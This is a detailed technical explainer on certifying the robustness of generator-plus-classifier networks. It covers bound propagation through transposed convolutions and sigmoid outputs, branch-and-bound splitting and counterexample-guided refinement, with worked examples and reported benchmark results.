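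The classifier then adds up the errors in the image bounds. Suppose the bounds on each of 784 pixels are off by 0.01, and each pixel has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 in the margin. If none of the errors cancel, the bound on the margin is too low by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78.

Whether relaxation errors cancel depends on where they arise. A hidden ReLU in the generator affects many pixels, but a backward pass combines those effects, so they can cancel, before relaxing the ReLU. An activation on the pixel itself, such as a sigmoid, adds a separate error for each pixel, and in the worst case all these errors lower the margin together.

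### Few inputs, many correlated values

Generators are hard to bound tightly because their activations all depend on the same few inputs and are therefore correlated. Ladner and colleagues, for example, describe competition problems with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. Interval bounds ignore the correlations, and the overestimate can grow with layer width.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates the size of the overestimate for a simple case, a network of two linear layers with random weights and d values in between. The expected width of the true output range, divided by the expected width that intervals give, is

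√π Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d this is about 1.25/√d. The square root appears because each input reaches the output along d paths. Their effects have random signs, so they mostly cancel and their sum grows like √d. Intervals add the absolute values, which grow like d.

If the generator's output has no activation, its last layer and the classifier's first layer have this form, with the pixels as the values in between. According to the formula, the intervals are about 22 times too wide for 784 pixels and about 44 times too wide for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so a small latent space doesn't help. Trained weights aren't random, so these figures are only rough estimates.

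Methods that track the latent numbers avoid this loss but have another limitation. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) reports that convex relaxations couldn't prove meaningful bounds when a generator interpolates between images, because even the most precise convex relaxation may include many nonsensical images. A convex set contains the average of any two of its points. Suppose a latent number tilts a handwritten 1 to the left at z = −1 and to the right at z = 1. The average of these two images is a faint cross, and a convex relaxation over the whole range must include it at z = 0, even though the generator draws an upright 1 there.

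A classifier with ReLUs can give the cross a lower margin than either tilted digit, making the cross a spurious counterexample. This couldn't happen if the margin were a weighted sum of the pixels, because the cross's margin would then be the average of the two digits' margins. Better slopes can't remove the counterexample, but a smaller latent box can, because the digits at its two ends are more alike.

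*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tracking a shared cause can matter. It bounds the error of decoders that rebuild CIFAR-10 images from received radio symbols, each a pair of numbers. All the received symbols in a transmission are off by the same unknown rotation. Le and colleagues compared two ways of describing this rotation to the verifier. One gave each number its own interval, wide enough for any permitted rotation. The other made the rotation an input, described by two numbers, and added a linear layer that applies it to all the symbols. Both also allowed separate random noise on every number.

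They tested their largest decoder with rotations of up to 10 degrees, after retraining it to be less sensitive to its input. Ten images, five noise levels and seven limits on the average pixel error gave 350 properties to prove. The verifier proved 19 of them with separate intervals and 192 with the shared rotation. Optimising the slopes with α-CROWN proved no properties beyond those proved with DeepPoly's fixed slopes, and plain interval propagation proved none at all. The separate intervals here were at the decoder's input rather than between a generator and a classifier, but the error has the same source.

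### What a transposed convolution does

An ordinary convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. A transposed convolution works the other way round: each input value multiplies a whole copy of the kernel, and the layer adds the copies together where they overlap. The stride s is the distance between neighbouring copies. In one dimension, with input x and kernel w, the output is

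y[n] = Σ_m x[m] w[n − sm].

Take the input (a, b), the kernel (1, 2, 1) and a stride of 2. The first value contributes (a, 2a, a) at positions 0 to 2, and the second contributes (b, 2b, b) at positions 2 to 4. The output is

(a, 2a, a + b, 2b, b).

The length matches the formula for this layer, called *ConvTranspose*, in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. Without padding, the output length is stride × (input length − 1) + kernel length, which here is 2 × (2 − 1) + 3 = 5.

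Every output is a weighted sum of inputs, so the layer needs no relaxation. A backward pass arrives with one coefficient for each output, say (g_0, g_1, g_2, g_3, g_4). Substituting the formulas for the outputs and collecting terms gives

(g_0 + 2g_1 + g_2)a + (g_2 + 2g_3 + g_4)b.

This is an ordinary convolution with stride 2, in which the kernel (1, 2, 1) moves over the coefficients two places at a time. More generally, according to *ConvTranspose 1*, oneAPI's specification of the layer, a transposed convolution does the same computation as the gradient of an ordinary convolution with respect to its input.

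Now let a = z and b = −z, with z between −1 and 1. The output is (z, 2z, 0, −2z, −z), so the middle value is always zero. Interval propagation keeps only the ranges of a and b, which are both −1 to 1, so it gives the middle value a range of −2 to 2. The other four ranges are exact because each value depends on only one input. A backward pass from the middle value starts with the coefficients (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), rewrites the value as a + b, and then substitutes z and −z to get 0.

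If a ReLU follows, the loose interval can loosen later bounds too. With a range of −2 to 2, the line that bounds the ReLU from above is 0.5t + 1, so an output that is always zero gets an upper bound of 1. This can happen even in a verifier that uses a backward pass for the margin, if it uses intervals for the hidden neurons to save time.

Ordinary convolutions have the same problem. One with kernel (1, 1) also adds z and −z, and interval arithmetic gives the sum the same range. In a full-sized network, each output of a transposed convolution with a 4 × 4 kernel, a stride of 2 and 64 input channels sums 2 × 2 × 64 = 256 terms away from the edges, while each output of an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels sums 3 × 3 × 64 = 576.

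The bigger difference is in the number of neurons. A generator might enlarge a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels to 8 × 8 with 128 channels, and then to 16 × 16 with 64. Each step quadruples the number of positions and halves the number of channels, so the neuron count doubles, from 4,096 to 8,192 to 16,384. Each of these neurons may need a relaxation.

Some generators use upsampling followed by an ordinary convolution instead. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each value, so (a, b) becomes (a, a, b, b). A convolution with kernel (1, 1) then gives (a, 2a, a + b, 2b, b), the same output as before, and intervals lose precision at the same place. Le and colleagues prove that every such pair of layers is equivalent to some transposed convolution, but no such pair with upsampling by 2 can reproduce a transposed convolution with kernel (1, 3, 1). Replacing a transposed convolution with upsampling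 and a convolution may therefore require retraining, and the change doesn't tighten the bounds by itself.

Batch normalisation, which rescales values to make training more stable, is also affine after training. It multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant, so a verifier can merge it into a neighbouring convolution. The multiplication scales the error and the true range by the same factor.

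### Memory and tool support

A bound that is exact in principle can still need too much memory to compute. For example, a transposed convolution that turns a 16 × 16 grid with 64 channels into a 32 × 32 grid with 32 channels has 32,768 weights in its 4 × 4 kernel. Written out as a full matrix, the layer has about 537 million entries, nearly all zero, which take up 2.1 gigabytes at four bytes each. Le and colleagues explain that α-CROWN avoids such matrices for ordinary convolutions by storing only the patch of coefficients that each neuron depends on.

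Forward methods need memory for a different reason. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier based on star sets, which generalise zonotopes. A star set has a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far a point can move along each direction. An affine layer transforms the centre and every direction exactly. In the example above, the centre is (0, 0) and the only direction is (1, −1). The transposed convolution turns this direction into (1, 2, 0, −2, −1), so the star set records that the middle value never moves.

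With eight latent numbers, a star set starts with a centre and eight directions. For a layer of 32,768 values, these nine arrays take up just over a megabyte. But over-approximating an unstable ReLU can add a direction, as it adds a noise symbol to a zonotope. If 10,000 earlier ReLUs each added one, the same layer would need about 1.3 gigabytes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that for zonotopes in fully connected layers, memory grows with the square of the layer's width and computing time with its cube when the number of symbols grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Convolutions take less time because each output depends on few inputs, and Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version of nnenum, a star-set verifier, also uses this sparsity to save memory.

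To avoid running out of memory, a verifier may merge noise symbols or fall back on intervals for hidden neurons. These remedies often loosen the bounds because they discard some of the correlations that kept them tight.

Some verifiers don't support transposed convolutions, so they give no bound at all. Le and colleagues report that α-CROWN doesn't support the layer natively. The layer is linear and its rule is just the convolution derived above, so their statement that it would need its own relaxation rule is misleading. They lacked efficient code for the rule in α-CROWN's patch format. They called writing this code a difficult engineering task and replaced the layers with upsampling and convolution instead.

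Transposed convolutions are easier for star-set tools to handle, because they only need to run the layer forward on each direction of the set. Ladner and colleagues say that nnenum can pass sets through every linear layer that the ONNX software supports, which should include transposed convolutions. Tumlin and colleagues list "TC", presumably transposed convolution, among NNV3's supported layers, but leave autoencoders to future work. Bright, another 2026 entrant, accepts only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

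### Evidence from generators of different sizes

The most direct test would compare the bounds with the true ranges after each layer of a trained generator. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Le and colleagues report this comparison, but both give results for generators of more than one size.

Wu and colleagues raised the latent radius δ in steps of 0.02 to find the largest they could certify for the first 100 test images that each classifier labelled correctly. The results below come from a single pass of DeepPoly/CROWN, without branch and bound or refinement. All the generators have one hidden ReLU layer and a sigmoid on every pixel value.

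| Shift | Hidden ReLUs in generator | Final layer of generator | Mean δ, first classifier | Mean δ, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST shear | 200 | Fully connected | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| MNIST shear | 400 | Fully connected | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 4,096 | 1 × 1 convolution | 0.219 | 0.176 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 4,096 | 3 × 3 convolution | 0.131 | 0.120 |

On MNIST, doubling the size of the generator's hidden layer reduced the certified radius by more than a fifth. With a third classifier, the larger generator reduced the radius from 0.099 to 0.082. Enlarging the classifier had much less effect. With the smaller generator, the radius fell only from 0.104 for the first classifier, which has hidden layers of 32 and 32 neurons, to 0.099 for the third, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64.

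The larger difference on CIFAR-10 isn't evidence about depth or transposed convolution, because the two generators have the same number of layers and hidden neurons, and neither contains a transposed convolution. They differ only in the filters of the last layer. Each colour value of a pixel is a weighted sum of four hidden neurons with 1 × 1 filters, and of 36 with 3 × 3 filters, except at the edges. Summing more neurons could loosen the bounds, which would fit the results.

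The same δ may also change the two generators' images by different amounts, since δ is relative to each trained model. If one unit of δ changed the second generator's image 1.67 times as much as the first's, that alone could explain the drop from 0.219 to 0.131. The MNIST comparison has the same weakness. Chance is a less likely explanation on CIFAR-10, since the standard deviations across images imply an uncertainty of only about 0.01 in each mean.

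Le and colleagues avoid the problem of latent units by bounding the decoder's average pixel error for a stated level of radio noise. At the lowest noise level they tested, the bound was 0.10 for a decoder with 7,700 parameters and 0.19 for one with 29,100. For a decoder with 143,400 parameters, it was above 1 at every noise level, too high to be useful. They attribute the increase to the number of latent symbols, which rose from 32 to 192 to 256. The largest decoder also had an extra layer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either change.

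Even the largest decoder could get a useful bound. Retraining it with the same architecture to be less sensitive to its input brought its bound down to 0.08 at the lowest noise level. Part of that improvement must be real robustness rather than tighter bounding, because the retrained decoder's output changes less.

A test with real radio hardware gives a rough idea of how loose the bounds remained. Le and colleagues sent one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes 30 times and compared the largest error for each image with its certified bound. The largest errors were between 38% and 65% of the bounds. The true worst case is at least as large as any error observed under the permitted conditions, so these bounds were at most about 2.6 times the true worst case.

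## How are sigmoid and tanh output layers bounded?

The last affine layer of a generator can output any number, but pixel values must lie in a fixed range, so most image generators end in an S-shaped activation. The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to one between −1 and 1. Wu and colleagues define an S-shaped function as a bounded, twice differentiable function whose slope is never negative and which has exactly one inflection point. For the sigmoid and tanh, that point is at zero, and the curve bends upwards to the left of it and downwards to the right.

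Each output value needs its own activation, so Wu and colleagues' generators have 784 sigmoids for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the composed network, these sigmoids lie between the generator's ReLUs and the classifier's. The smallest MNIST pair has 200 hidden ReLUs in the generator and 64 in the classifier, so sigmoids make up three quarters of its activations. Sigmoids are also harder to handle than ReLUs, because a verifier can split a ReLU at zero into two exactly linear cases, while no finite number of linear pieces reproduces a sigmoid.

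### Chords and tangents

A linear relaxation needs one line above the curve and one below it over the input range from l to u. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* builds these lines from chords and tangents. The chord joins the two ends of the curve and has slope (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l). The tangent at a point d is

σ(d) + σ′(d)(t − d), where σ′(d) = σ(d)(1 − σ(d)).

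The position of the range determines which line goes where:

| Input range | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Left of zero | Chord | Tangent at any d in the range |
| Right of zero | Tangent at any d in the range | Chord |
| Across zero | Tangent that passes through the left end and touches at some d ≥ 0 | Tangent that passes through the right end and touches at some d ≤ 0 |

When the range lies on one side of zero, the curve bends only one way, so the verifier can use any tangent as a bound. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the tangent at the midpoint of the range for tanh, which minimizes the area between the tangent and the chord.

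If the range includes zero, the point where the upper line touches the curve has to satisfy

σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l).

This equation has no simple solution, so the verifier finds d by binary search. If d is larger than u, the chord is a valid upper line and replaces the tangent. The lower line follows the mirror-image rule.

Checking that a line bounds the curve is easier than finding such a line. *Certified but Private* (2026), a paper on zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true), shows that it is enough to check four points, however wide the range. These are the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line, because the distance between line and curve can be smallest only at one of these.

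### A sigmoid with inputs from −4 to 4

At the ends of this range, the sigmoid's values are 0.018 and 0.982. To find the upper line, the search starts with d between 0 and 4. The tangent at d = 2 has a height of 0.25 at the left end, well above the curve, so it is valid but too high. The tangent at d = 1 has a height of −0.25 there and cuts through the curve, so it isn't a valid bound. The search converges on d ≈ 1.54, where the slope is 0.145. The lower line touches the curve at −1.54, and the relaxation is

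0.145t + 0.400 ≤ σ(t) ≤ 0.145t + 0.600.

The two lines are 0.199 apart. They are parallel because both the curve and the range are symmetric about zero. Their slopes differ when the range is asymmetric. The lines also extend beyond the valid pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The upper line reaches 1.18 at t = 4, and the lower line falls to −0.18 at t = −4.

A verifier could avoid the search by giving both lines the curve's smallest slope in the range, which is 0.018. The lower line would pass through the left end of the curve and the upper line through the right end. Both would be valid, but they would be 0.82 apart.

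The gap grows quickly with the width of the range at first:

| Input range | Distance between the lines |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.009 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.055 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.199 |
| −8 to 8 | 0.412 |

The linear bounds on a sigmoid are tight when its input range is narrow, because a short stretch of the curve is almost straight. They can also be tight over a wide range if the sigmoid is saturated, meaning that its output is nearly constant. When every input is above 4, for example, the output lies between 0.982 and 1, so two horizontal lines less than 0.02 apart can bound it. The bounds are loosest for pixels that could be nearly black or nearly white depending on the latent point.

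All of this also applies to tanh, because tanh(t) = 2σ(2t) − 1. A tanh with inputs from −2 to 2 has the same shape as the sigmoid above but is twice as tall, so its lines are 0.398 apart on an output scale from −1 to 1.

### From pixels to the margin

By the time a backward pass reaches the image, the classifier's weights have given each pixel a coefficient. As with ReLUs, the coefficient's sign determines which line the verifier uses in place of the sigmoid or tanh curve. Each pixel lowers the bound by the absolute value of its coefficient times the distance between the curve and that line.

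Suppose each pixel's coefficient is 0.05 or −0.05, and 100 of a digit's 784 pixels have sigmoid inputs between −4 and 4. At a latent point where all 100 inputs are zero, each bounding line is about 0.1 from the sigmoid curve, so these pixels lower the bound by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the other 684 pixels are background whose inputs stay below −6, their values lie between 0 and 0.0025. Together they lower the bound by at most 684 × 0.05 × 0.0025, which is less than 0.09.

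Tracking the latent numbers doesn't remove this error. Let z lie between −1 and 1, and let a generator draw the pixels

p_1 = σ(4z) and p_2 = σ(−4z).

The outputs p_1 and p_2 always sum to 1, so a margin of p_1 + p_2 − 0.85 is always 0.15. Their linear lower bounds are 0.145(4z) + 0.400 and −0.145(4z) + 0.400. When these are added, the z terms cancel, but the constants give a lower bound on the margin of 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. Interval propagation gives a much looser bound of −0.81.

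### Better tangent points

The rule for ranges across zero can produce a loose lower bound. For inputs from −4 to 1, the lower line passes through the right end of the curve and touches the curve at about t = −0.49. At t = −4 the line falls to −0.45, although the sigmoid is never negative. If the margin is lowest where this pixel is darkest, a tangent at t = −4 would be far better, since it gives the exact value of 0.018 there. But that tangent is nearly flat, so it would be very loose at t = 1.

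Every tangent that touches between −4 and −0.49 is a valid lower line, so a verifier can treat the touching point as a variable and adjust it to raise the final bound, as α-CROWN does with ReLU slopes. This differs from minimising the error at each neuron separately, and *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports that tighter lines on individual neurons sometimes loosen the output bounds.

Whether DeepPoly's or CROWN's fixed rule works better also depends on the network. The two are equivalent for ReLUs, but Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* that the rules draw different lines for sigmoid and tanh. On a six-layer sigmoid classifier with 100 neurons per layer, CROWN proved 53 of 100 images robust and DeepPoly proved 30. On a tanh classifier of the same size, DeepPoly proved 38 and CROWN proved 18.

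Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, adjust the slope instead of the touching point. For a slope m, they compute how high the line must be to clear the curve:

b(m) = the largest value of σ(t) − mt for t between l and u.

The line mt + b(m) is then valid for any m, so optimisation cannot make the bound unsound. The largest value occurs either at an end of the range or where the curve's slope equals m. Those points have closed-form formulas, so no binary search is needed. For the sigmoid, they are where σ(t) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m). For tanh, they are artanh(±√(1 − m)), which the paper misprints as arctan.

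They compared their method with α-CROWN on classifiers with six layers of 500 neurons, using 100 MNIST images. Before optimisation, their method proved more images robust than α-CROWN did, with 29 against 27 for the sigmoid network and 16 against 10 for the tanh network. After 20 optimisation steps, the two methods tied at 33 on the sigmoid network, and theirs led by 21 to 20 on the tanh network. Optimisation let α-CROWN prove six more images robust on the sigmoid network but increased its total time from 16 seconds to 53 minutes.

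In the two-pixel example, optimisation doesn't improve the bound because the lines with slope 0.145 already give the highest one possible. A proof therefore needs something other than one pair of lines per sigmoid.

### Joint bounds on groups of pixels

Separate relaxations allow both pixels to lie on their lower lines at once, even though one pixel must get brighter when the other gets darker. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) rules out some of these combinations by relaxing small groups of activations together, usually three to five at a time.

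For each group, PRIMA encloses the possible inputs in a shape that limits their sums and differences as well as their individual ranges. It splits this shape where the activations' curvature changes, which for a sigmoid would naturally be at zero, and bounds the activations with tighter lines on each part. It then computes a convex set that contains all the parts and adds that set's constraints to a linear program.

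In the two-pixel example, the sigmoid inputs are 4z and −4z, so one is positive when the other is negative. Whether z is positive or negative, a chord for the brighter pixel and the best tangent for the darker one give p_1 + p_2 ≥ 0.859. The constraint therefore holds over the whole range and raises the bound on the margin from −0.05 to about 0.01, which is enough for a proof.

On MNIST classifiers, PRIMA proved robustness for up to 30 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly with sigmoid networks (73 against 43) and up to 34 more with tanh networks (52 against 18). Joint constraints may also help at a generator's output layer, because all the pixels depend on the same few latent numbers, but PRIMA can use only a small selection of the about 80 million groups of three that 784 pixels form. Müller and colleagues tested PRIMA on classifiers and a driving network, not on generators.

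### More pieces from the start

Another remedy is to bound each sigmoid with several straight pieces. With the best lines on each piece, cutting the range from −4 to 4 into two equal parts reduces the gap from 0.199 to about 0.14, and cutting it into three reduces it to at most 0.05.

Wu and colleagues tested bounds made of two or three linear pieces on their six MNIST pairs of generator and classifier. They bounded every sigmoid above and below this way, then ran Marabou, a solver that searches through the possible cases, for up to 20 minutes per problem. For the smallest pair, the two-piece and three-piece bounds both certified a mean latent radius of 0.137, while the same solver reached 0.139 with a single straight line for each bound. The extra pieces improved on the straight lines for only one of the six pairs, and three pieces did better than two only once.

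The bounds on each sigmoid were tighter, so the likely explanation is the extra searching. With two pieces above and two below, the solver has as many as 1,568 additional two-way choices to make for one digit, and most of them probably don't matter for the proof. Wu and colleagues certified larger radii by adding pieces only where they were needed to rule out a spurious counterexample.

### Splitting one activation at a time

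GenBaB, a method by Shi and colleagues that runs inside α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound from ReLUs to other nonlinear functions. If the initial bound doesn't prove the property, GenBaB chooses one neuron and splits its input range in two at a point p. The verifier computes new lines that bound the activation on each part, then uses them to bound the margin in both cases. It discards any case whose margin it proves is positive and keeps splitting the rest until none remain or time runs out.

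Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero removes the relaxation error, but the same split on a sigmoid with inputs from −4 to 4 leaves a gap of 0.14 in each half. Further splits shrink the gap, but each one can double the number of cases, so it matters a great deal which neuron is split.

Computing the true improvement for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. Cutting a neuron's range changes only the lines of the activations that the neuron feeds directly, so GenBaB reuses the coefficients it already computed for the later layers and carries the bound back through the new lines to the neuron. To avoid continuing through all the earlier layers, it then substitutes a linear bound it saved during the initial verification, which bounds the neuron in terms of the network's inputs. This gives an estimate of the new margin bound.

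BaBSR, an older method for ReLU networks, takes a cruder shortcut by going back only one step and then ignoring the remaining linear terms, which describe how the neuron depends on the input.

GenBaB looks up the cutting point p in a table. It builds the table before verifying any images. For each range in a grid of possible ranges, it finds the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid model and 55 seconds for a tanh model, and GenBaB reuses it for every image.

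Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on the first 100 MNIST test images, using pixel-wise balls as input sets. The last column counts the images where an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could verify more images than that.

| Classifier | PRIMA | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 73 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
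| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 51 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 61 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 68 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 52 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 30 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Splitting helped on six of the eight networks, though often only slightly. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the other two were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because those networks had no robustness training.

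The gains were larger on CIFAR-10 classifiers that they had trained for robustness. They left out images that plain CROWN could already prove robust and images on which an attack could fool the classifier. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, GenBaB raised the number of images proved robust from 28 to 58 on a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, and from 25 to 49 on a tanh network of the same size. On a sigmoid network with 500 neurons per layer, the number rose only from 16 to 24.

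Most of the improvement came from how GenBaB chooses which neurons to split. On the smaller sigmoid network, choosing neurons with a version of BaBSR and cutting every range at its midpoint verified 34 images. GenBaB's way of choosing neurons raised this to 57, and its table of cutting points added one more. The table added at most one image on any sigmoid or tanh network, but eight on one network with a different activation.

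None of these results involve an image generator. Besides classifiers, Shi and colleagues tested a network that plans the output of power stations. Like a composed network, it mixes ReLUs with sigmoids and other functions. GenBaB proved all 22 of the network's provable properties, compared with 16 without splitting. Splitting only the ReLUs, with neurons chosen the same way, was enough to prove 21.

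It is hard to predict from this how well GenBaB would work on a generator's output layer. The sigmoid classifiers have S-shaped activations in successive hidden layers, so errors from early layers can loosen the lines in later ones. A generator like those of Wu and colleagues has only one such layer, which should help, but its slack may be spread over hundreds of pixels. In the earlier example with 100 uncertain pixels, splitting the ranges of ten in two could create 1,024 cases and would recover at most a tenth of the lost 0.5.

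Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, won the 2026 competition and entered every set of problems, including the Wu group's shear generator. The competition scored the whole tool, so its results don't show how much GenBaB contributed on that generator.

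## How does counterexample-guided refinement remove false alarms?

GenBaB decides which activation to split by estimating how much each split would raise the bound. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a solver instead looks for a point that violates the property in the relaxed problem. If the violation is spurious, at least one sigmoid's output at that point is off the real curve, and the verifier tightens that sigmoid's relaxation around the point.

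Counterexample-guided refinement comes from hardware and software verification. *Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) applies it to logical formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions, so that solvers for simpler arithmetic can handle them. Wu and colleagues adapted it to networks with S-shaped activations in order to verify generators with sigmoid outputs.

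### Abstract, Prove and Refine

The algorithm is a loop built from three functions. One of them, Abstract, runs once to create the first relaxed problem. It bounds each sigmoid with the two straight lines that DeepPoly/CROWN would use and keeps the rest of the composed network exact, including every ReLU.

Prove passes the problem to a solver, which can be any that accepts piecewise-linear constraints and returns counterexamples. Wu and colleagues chose Marabou, which searches through the ReLUs' cases. If Marabou shows that no violation exists, the property holds and the loop ends. Otherwise it returns an assignment, with a value for every latent variable and for the input and output of every neuron.

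Refine checks the assignment against the real sigmoids. Suppose the assignment gives a sigmoid the input τ and the output q. If q = σ(τ), Refine skips that sigmoid. If not, it adds a bound that rules out the pair (τ, q). If every sigmoid passes the check, the counterexample is real and the loop reports that the property is false. Otherwise, Prove runs again on the tightened problem.

Marabou treats ReLUs exactly, so every false alarm here comes from a sigmoid. In other verifiers, relaxed ReLUs are a common source of false alarms.

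### Excluding one point

Take a sigmoid with inputs between −4 and 4. Its initial relaxation is

0.145t + 0.400 ≤ σ(t) ≤ 0.145t + 0.600.

Suppose Marabou returns an assignment in which this sigmoid has input 0 and output 0.42. The relaxation allows this, since 0.42 lies between 0.400 and 0.600, but the real sigmoid outputs 0.5. Refine adds a lower bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve at t = 0:

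σ(t) ≥ 0.5 + 0.25t for t ≤ 0,

σ(t) ≥ 0.5 + 0.1205t for t > 0.

The left segment lies on the tangent at zero, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.25. The curve bends upwards to the left of zero, so it stays above this tangent. The right segment is the chord from (0, 0.5) to the end of the curve at (4, 0.982), and its slope is (0.982 − 0.5)/4 = 0.1205. The curve bends downwards to the right of zero, so it stays above the chord. The new bound is therefore sound, and it excludes the spurious point because it requires an output of at least 0.5 when the input is 0.

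The old lines stay in the problem, which helps on the far left, where the old lower bound is tighter. At t = −4 it is −0.18, while the new one is −0.5. The new bound is higher from about t = −0.95 to the right end, where the two meet. Using both leaves nearly a third less area between the curve and its lower bound than using the old one alone.

No straight line could have excluded this point. The old lower line touches the curve at t = −1.54 and t = 4. Any line that stays below the curve at both inputs is at most 0.400 at t = 0, so it would still allow an output of 0.42. Optimising the line, as α-CROWN does, therefore can't exclude such a point. The new bound excludes it because it bends, but the bend adds work for the solver, which may have to treat t ≤ 0 and t > 0 as separate cases.

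### The slopes in general

For a spurious point (τ, q), the new bound has the form

h(t) = σ(τ) + β(t − τ) for t ≤ τ,

h(t) = σ(τ) + γ(t − τ) for t > τ.

It always passes through the curve at τ, so only the slopes β and γ depend on the case. When the spurious point lies below the curve and the input range runs from l to u, Wu and colleagues choose them as follows:

| Position | Left slope β | Right slope γ |
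|---|---|---|
| Whole range left of zero | Tangent at τ | Tangent at τ |
| Range crosses zero, τ < 0 | Tangent at τ | No steeper than the curve anywhere from τ to u |
| Range crosses zero, τ = 0 | Tangent at τ | Chord from τ to u |
| Range crosses zero, τ > 0 | Steep enough to stay below the whole curve from l to τ | Chord from τ to u |
| Whole range right of zero | Chord from l to τ | Chord from τ to u |

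If the point lies above the curve, the rules are mirror images of these. If an S-shaped function's inflection point isn't at zero, the inflection point replaces zero in the rules. When the whole range is left of zero, both slopes are the same, so the bound is one straight line and adds no extra case for the solver.

Most of these slopes are the best possible for a bound that passes through the curve at τ. When the range crosses zero, the exceptions are the right slope if τ is negative and the left slope if τ is positive. Wu and colleagues use quick formulas for these two and note that a search could find better values.

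The loss can be large. For τ = −2.4 in the range from −4 to 4, the condition in the table limits the right slope to 0.018, the curve's slope at t = 4, although a slope of 0.076 would also be sound. For τ = 2.4, the soundness proof keeps the left segment under a very low line that starts at the left end of the curve. This requires a slope of at least 0.345, so the bound drops quickly to the left of τ, although 0.191 would be enough to stay below the curve.

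### Three rounds on two pixels

The loop can turn a failed proof into a successful one for the earlier two-pixel generator. The generator outputs pixel values p_1 = σ(4z) and p_2 = σ(−4z) for z between −1 and 1. The margin p_1 + p_2 − 0.85 is always 0.15, but bounding each sigmoid with straight lines gives a lower bound of −0.05, so the initial proof fails.

Suppose the solver first returns z = 0 with both pixels at 0.400. Refine adds the two-segment bound from the example above to both sigmoids. This removes the false alarm near z = 0, but another remains at z = 0.6. The sigmoid inputs there are 2.4 and −2.4, and the bounds still allow pixel values of 0.789 and 0.052. Their sum is 0.841, which gives a margin of −0.009. The true pixel values are 0.917 and 0.083, so Refine adds a bound at each of the two sigmoid inputs.

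The solver can still find the mirror image of this violation at z = −0.6, and a third round removes it. With a left slope of 0.345 for τ = 2.4 and a right slope of 0.018 for τ = −2.4, the smallest margin the bounds now allow is about 0.005. The solver finds no further violation, and the proof succeeds with six added bounds. If the solver returned different points, the proof could take more or fewer rounds.

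### How many bounds to add at once

An assignment for a generated digit can have wrong values at hundreds of pixels. Refine could add a bound for each of these pixels, but every bound with a bend may add another case split for the solver. One bound is enough to exclude the assignment, but adding only one per round could take many rounds.

Wu and colleagues limit the first round to m = 30 new bounds and multiply the limit by k = 2 in each later round. Their pseudocode works through a list of sigmoids until it reaches the limit, without ranking them by the size of their errors or their influence on the margin.

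They tested six combinations of m and k on ten images for each of two generator–classifier pairs. Each time is an average over the problems that combination solved.

| m | k | MNIST solved | MNIST time (s) | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 139.5 | 9 | 77.0 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 8 | 52.4 | 9 | 60.4 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 7 | 39.8 | 9 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 113.6 | 9 | 55.3 |
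| 30 | 2 | 10 | 121.0 | 10 | 100.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 9 | 64.6 | 10 | 82.2 |

Larger values of m generally meant fewer rounds. With k = 1.5, for example, the MNIST average fell from 2.1 rounds at m = 10 to 0.9 at m = 50. But the solver had more bounds to handle in each round, and on MNIST it solved fewer problems. On CIFAR-10, the larger values saved time without reducing the number of problems solved. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, concludes that the best values vary between problems and suggests rules that adapt them during a run.

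The combination m = 30 and k = 2 solved all 20 problems, but the test favoured it. Each problem used the largest latent radius already proved for that image, and those radii came from the main experiments, which used m = 30 and k = 2. The average times exclude unsolved problems, so combinations that failed on slow problems look faster than they were. With ten images per pair, a difference of one or two solved problems is weak evidence.

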